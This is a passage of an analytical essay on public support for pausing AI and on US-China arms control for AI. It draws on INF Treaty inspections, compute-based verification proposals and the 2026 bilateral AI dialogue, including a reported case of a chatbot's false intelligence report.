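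The exercise is a poor guide to how many people wanted to stop AI altogether, because the moderators removed statements they couldn't act on, including one that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all. It is also of little use for judging views on relations between states. OpenAI could change its own products in response to the public's wishes, but it couldn't have done much about Chinese products. Arms races were only one part of a category of six statements that also covered monopolies and open-source models.

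### If the rival doesn't pause

The polls that find support for restraint are vague about what the rival would do. Falling behind could mean getting a better chatbot six months late, or facing an army with weapons that one's own side can't match. Someone might accept the first but not the second. Even Change Research said only that America might lose its lead, so respondents could discount the possibility.

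Suppose Politico had told its respondents that a hostile country would keep developing AI regardless, and 14% of them had switched from wanting a pause to wanting more development, the same net shift Gallup found for weapons. By a rough calculation, support for a pause would have fallen to between 31% and 37%, and support for continuing would have risen to between 45% and 54%. Politico's results were close enough that this would have reversed the order in all six countries. There is no particular reason to expect the same shift, though, since Gallup asked about weapons and Politico about AI in general.

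Such a shift probably wouldn't eliminate the much larger American majorities for safety rules. If 14% of the voters in the Fox News poll changed sides, about two-thirds would still favour care. But a country can require safety tests while it keeps developing AI, so support for rules doesn't show that Americans would support a unilateral pause.

Some people want restraint. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, rejected the reasoning "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it" when she was asked about competition with China. She thinks the United States should act more humanely whatever China does. President Trump opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage. The two could agree about what China is doing and still disagree about how the United States should respond.

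To find out how many people hold each view, a pollster could ask three random groups whether their country should pause the development of more powerful AI. One group would read that the main rival had agreed to pause too, another that nobody knew what the rival would do, and the third that the rival would carry on. With about 400 people in each group, the poll would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between any two groups. The poll would need to run in China as well as in the West, because people on both sides can argue that the other won't stop.

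Researchers would also have to ask whether the first group believed what it had read. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, so many people who read that China had agreed to pause might answer as if it hadn't.

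## Would international rules make war less likely?

Agreements between states could make a war over AI less likely, even if the governments that sign them distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons by treaty because each could check what the other was doing. But most of the AI rules in place by December 2026 apply to companies and leave out armed forces, and the promises about military AI include no way to check whether states keep them.

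### Rules for companies and rules between states

People who want rules for AI often mean laws that make companies test their products. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive law of this kind, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The stated reason is that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to a hospital and an army, the Act can apply to the hospital's use but not to the army's. The Act therefore has almost no direct bearing on war between states. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty, also leaves out national defence.

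Even strict domestic laws do not end the rivalry between states. If every AI company in the United States and China had to pass demanding safety tests, neither government would learn what the other's laboratories had built, and the country with the better laboratories could still pull ahead.

Safety and reporting rules can still help indirectly. Safer products should cause fewer incidents like the Medicare breach, and compulsory reporting gives governments information they can share with other countries. The US government can't warn the Chinese government about a runaway AI agent if the company that runs it hasn't told anyone.

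### What an agreement can change

According to the bargaining theory of war, governments fight when they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust a deal to last. An agreement on AI can help with both problems and can also slow a crisis down.

Making states show each other what they have can reduce misjudgement. In the earlier example of two overconfident states, a peaceful split would become possible if inspections lowered each side's estimate of its chance of victory by ten percentage points.

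In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to expose cheating may also show a rival where to strike. For example, a rival that learned through inspections which buildings hold China's best AI chips would also know which buildings to bomb. A workable treaty has to reveal enough to prove compliance without making a country easier to attack, and for some weapons that may be impossible.

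Limits on AI development can prevent a sudden shift in power. In the worked example, peace held as long as the rising state's chance of winning grew to no more than 0.4. An agreement would therefore only have to slow AI development enough that neither state expected to be overwhelmed before the two could bargain again.

Delay may favour one side, however. If the American lead is only two or three months, a common limit could itself shift power by letting Chinese developers catch up. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

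A leading country may have little reason to accept equal limits, but states can also agree on unequal ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleships each for every three of Japan's. Japan came to resent the ratio and left the treaty at the end of 1936, which shows the weakness of such deals. A leading country could instead accept equal limits in return for something else, such as a trade concession.

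Governments that can talk quickly can explain what they are doing before a rival assumes the worst. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. President Johnson used the Washington-Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were heading to the area to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

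### How the INF Treaty worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, combined limits, inspections and a channel for messages. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some of these, such as the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, were especially dangerous in a crisis because they could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes, which left very little time to find out whether a warning was false.

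The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, then watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. The inspectors could also return at short notice, at first up to 20 times a year. The governments sent notices of these steps through new communication centres in Washington and Moscow. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

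Each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories around the clock. The Americans chose Votkinsk, in the Urals, because the plant still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of a banned one. They measured large vehicles as they left and could X-ray the missile canisters. In March 1990, after an argument about the new X-ray equipment, some missiles left before the Americans had scanned them. The two governments negotiated a settlement.

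Inspectors don't have to look everywhere to deter cheating. Suppose a country declares 100 sites and hides banned missiles at five of them. If inspectors visit 20 sites chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one of the five is

$$1-\frac{80\times79\times78\times77\times76}{100\times99\times98\times97\times96}\approx 0.68.$$

A government that faces a 68% chance of exposure every year has good reason not to cheat. That figure doesn't cover missiles at undeclared sites, so both sides also relied on satellites and spies.

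The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The treaty had lasted 31 years, and its collapse led to new missile programmes but no war between its members.

An AI treaty would be harder to write than a missile treaty. The United States could destroy its Pershing missiles without harming its economy because they were useful only for war, but the same chips can train a translation program and a system that picks targets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when outsiders can't tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is spread throughout an economy. Both are true of AI, and private companies own most of it. Software is also easy to copy,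 so a company that deletes a model can't prove that it hasn't kept a copy, whereas inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching it burn.

### What inspectors could count

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement concentrate on hardware, because the largest AI systems need physical things that are hard to hide.

| | Could a rival count it? | How might a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|
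| Large data centres | Yes, from satellite images and building work | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Power use | Yes, at large sites | Claim that the power is for other computing |
| Advanced chips | Mostly, because few factories make them | Smuggle them or under-report production |
| Training of a large model | Only with access to the chips or their records | Misreport what the chips were doing |
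| Small models, algorithms and copies of weights | No | Keep them on ordinary computers |

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them uses around 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. It needs power lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images.

Individual chips are harder to track. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Governments that can't narrow that range are far from a reliable count. To get one, they would probably have to register chips at the factory and track each one, as some American legislators have proposed for exports.

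Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would later repeat short stretches of the training to check that the results matched the fingerprints. If the developer had secretly trained a different model, the chips would hold fingerprints that didn't fit the record. Inspectors could therefore check the size of a training run without watching all of it, although someone they trusted would still need access to the developer's data.

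*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops such ideas into six largely independent layers of checks for sites with thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A cheating state would have to defeat several layers at once. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced determined attempts to fool them, so a government couldn't rely on them in a treaty today.

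Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and put any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, under monitoring. If each chip manages about $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, an unmonitored group of 16 would reach the ban after

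$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times4\times10^{14}}\approx1.6\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about five years. The ban is also very strict. GPT-4, released in 2023, is thought to have taken about 20 times as many operations, so the treaty would rule out today's leading models as well as future ones.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine any fixed limit. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer who stayed within the limit could after two years achieve what would now take

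$$2^{24/8}=8$$

times as much computing. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research itself, as the draft treaty proposes. Enforcing restrictions on research would mean inspecting what scientists write and discuss, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

### Cheating and enforcement

An inspection system doesn't have to catch every violation, and none would. When the US Senate debated the INF Treaty, Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, argued that the United States only had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the Soviet Union its benefits. In the worked example, peace would still hold if secret work raised the rising state's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.35.

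The faster AI can improve, the stricter that standard would be for AI. If progress takes years to affect military power, inspectors have time to notice a large hidden project. If an intelligence explosion could start at a modest site and give its owner a decisive lead within months, even minor cheating might be intolerable. The people who fear AI most therefore have the greatest need for a treaty, but they will also be the hardest to satisfy with one.

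Enforcing international rules could itself provoke conflict. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, their main public justification was that Iraq was hiding banned weapons in defiance of the United Nations. UN inspectors had returned a few months earlier and found no stockpiles, and the invaders found none either. A treaty that let its members attack data centres they suspected of breaking the rules would carry the same danger of war over a mistaken accusation. It would also share the problems of using sabotage as a deterrent.

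Nuclear powers have usually enforced their treaties by threatening to leave them. The threat works if leaving would hurt the country that cheats, and if the other side discovers the cheating before it has fallen too far behind. The threat couldn't have stopped Russia from building a banned cruise missile, but it kept a dispute about cheating from becoming a reason to fight. Under an AI treaty, countries could try smaller penalties first, such as cutting off the cheating country's supply of chips.

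### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks in an annual report that doesn't tell governments what to do. The dialogue lets governments, companies and others exchange views. Its first meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution that created the two bodies limits them to non-military uses of AI, so neither deals directly with war between states. The panel might reduce misjudgement by giving governments the same information about how fast AI is advancing, but it relies on published research and can't report what a secret military laboratory has achieved.

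China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in September, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The two countries therefore disagree about where to make the rules as well as what the rules should be.

The United States and China have both held back from some commitments on military AI. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for its responsible use, but the United States and China did not. In November China issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to Elbalad News, an Egyptian site that cites the South China Morning Post. The statement doesn't limit any weapons, and it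 isn't with the United States, the country China is competing with.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The clearest commitment dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This rules out the machine-launched attack that frightened people in the British focus groups. But it isn't a treaty, and neither government can check whether the other is complying, because whether a launch system waits for a person depends on software inside each country's most secret networks.

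The understanding that Bessent described two years later covers all major military operations and is much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could give a single approval for a whole operation. Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi only as wanting AI to remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

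Even a well-defined rule of this kind might not have prevented an incident that CNN reported in September. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) recounts that during the US conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment, and Huxiu gives inconsistent dates for the incident. If the account is right, people made every decision, so boarding the ship would still have complied with the rule about human involvement. A rule that somebody must check such a report before forces move would have protected the Chinese better.

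The September 2026 agreements between the United States and China set up ways to communicate about AI but do not limit what either country may build. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and the Chinese government of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

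Trade officials, rather than military officers, lead the dialogue. The first round took place within the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, says the next round was due on 27 November. Its results do not seem to have been made public, and neither government appears to have announced by early December that the incident channel was working.

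The word "incident" has no published definition. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also cited in the article, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack.

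A phone call alone would provide little assurance. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing think it equally likely that this was an attack or an accident. An innocent American government would always call it an accident, and a guilty one would do so perhaps 90% of the time. After the call, the probability that it was an attack is still

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times1}\approx0.47.$$

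If the Americans also hand over the agent's records, and a guilty government could fake them convincingly only 20% of the time, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times1}\approx0.17.$$

The channel would be much more useful if the two countries agreed in advance which records to share. Companies would resist because the records could reveal how their models work. A government can also make its denial more believable by calling before the other side notices the intrusion, since a spy would be very unlikely to do that.

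The two armed forces have their own channels, which matter more in a military crisis. They held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differing views within the US administration have slowed the negotiations. None of these talks is specifically about AI, but an officer who needs to know why a drone is approaching a ship would use this kind of contact.

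Such channels have failed when relations were at their worst. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and that they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China refused the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.
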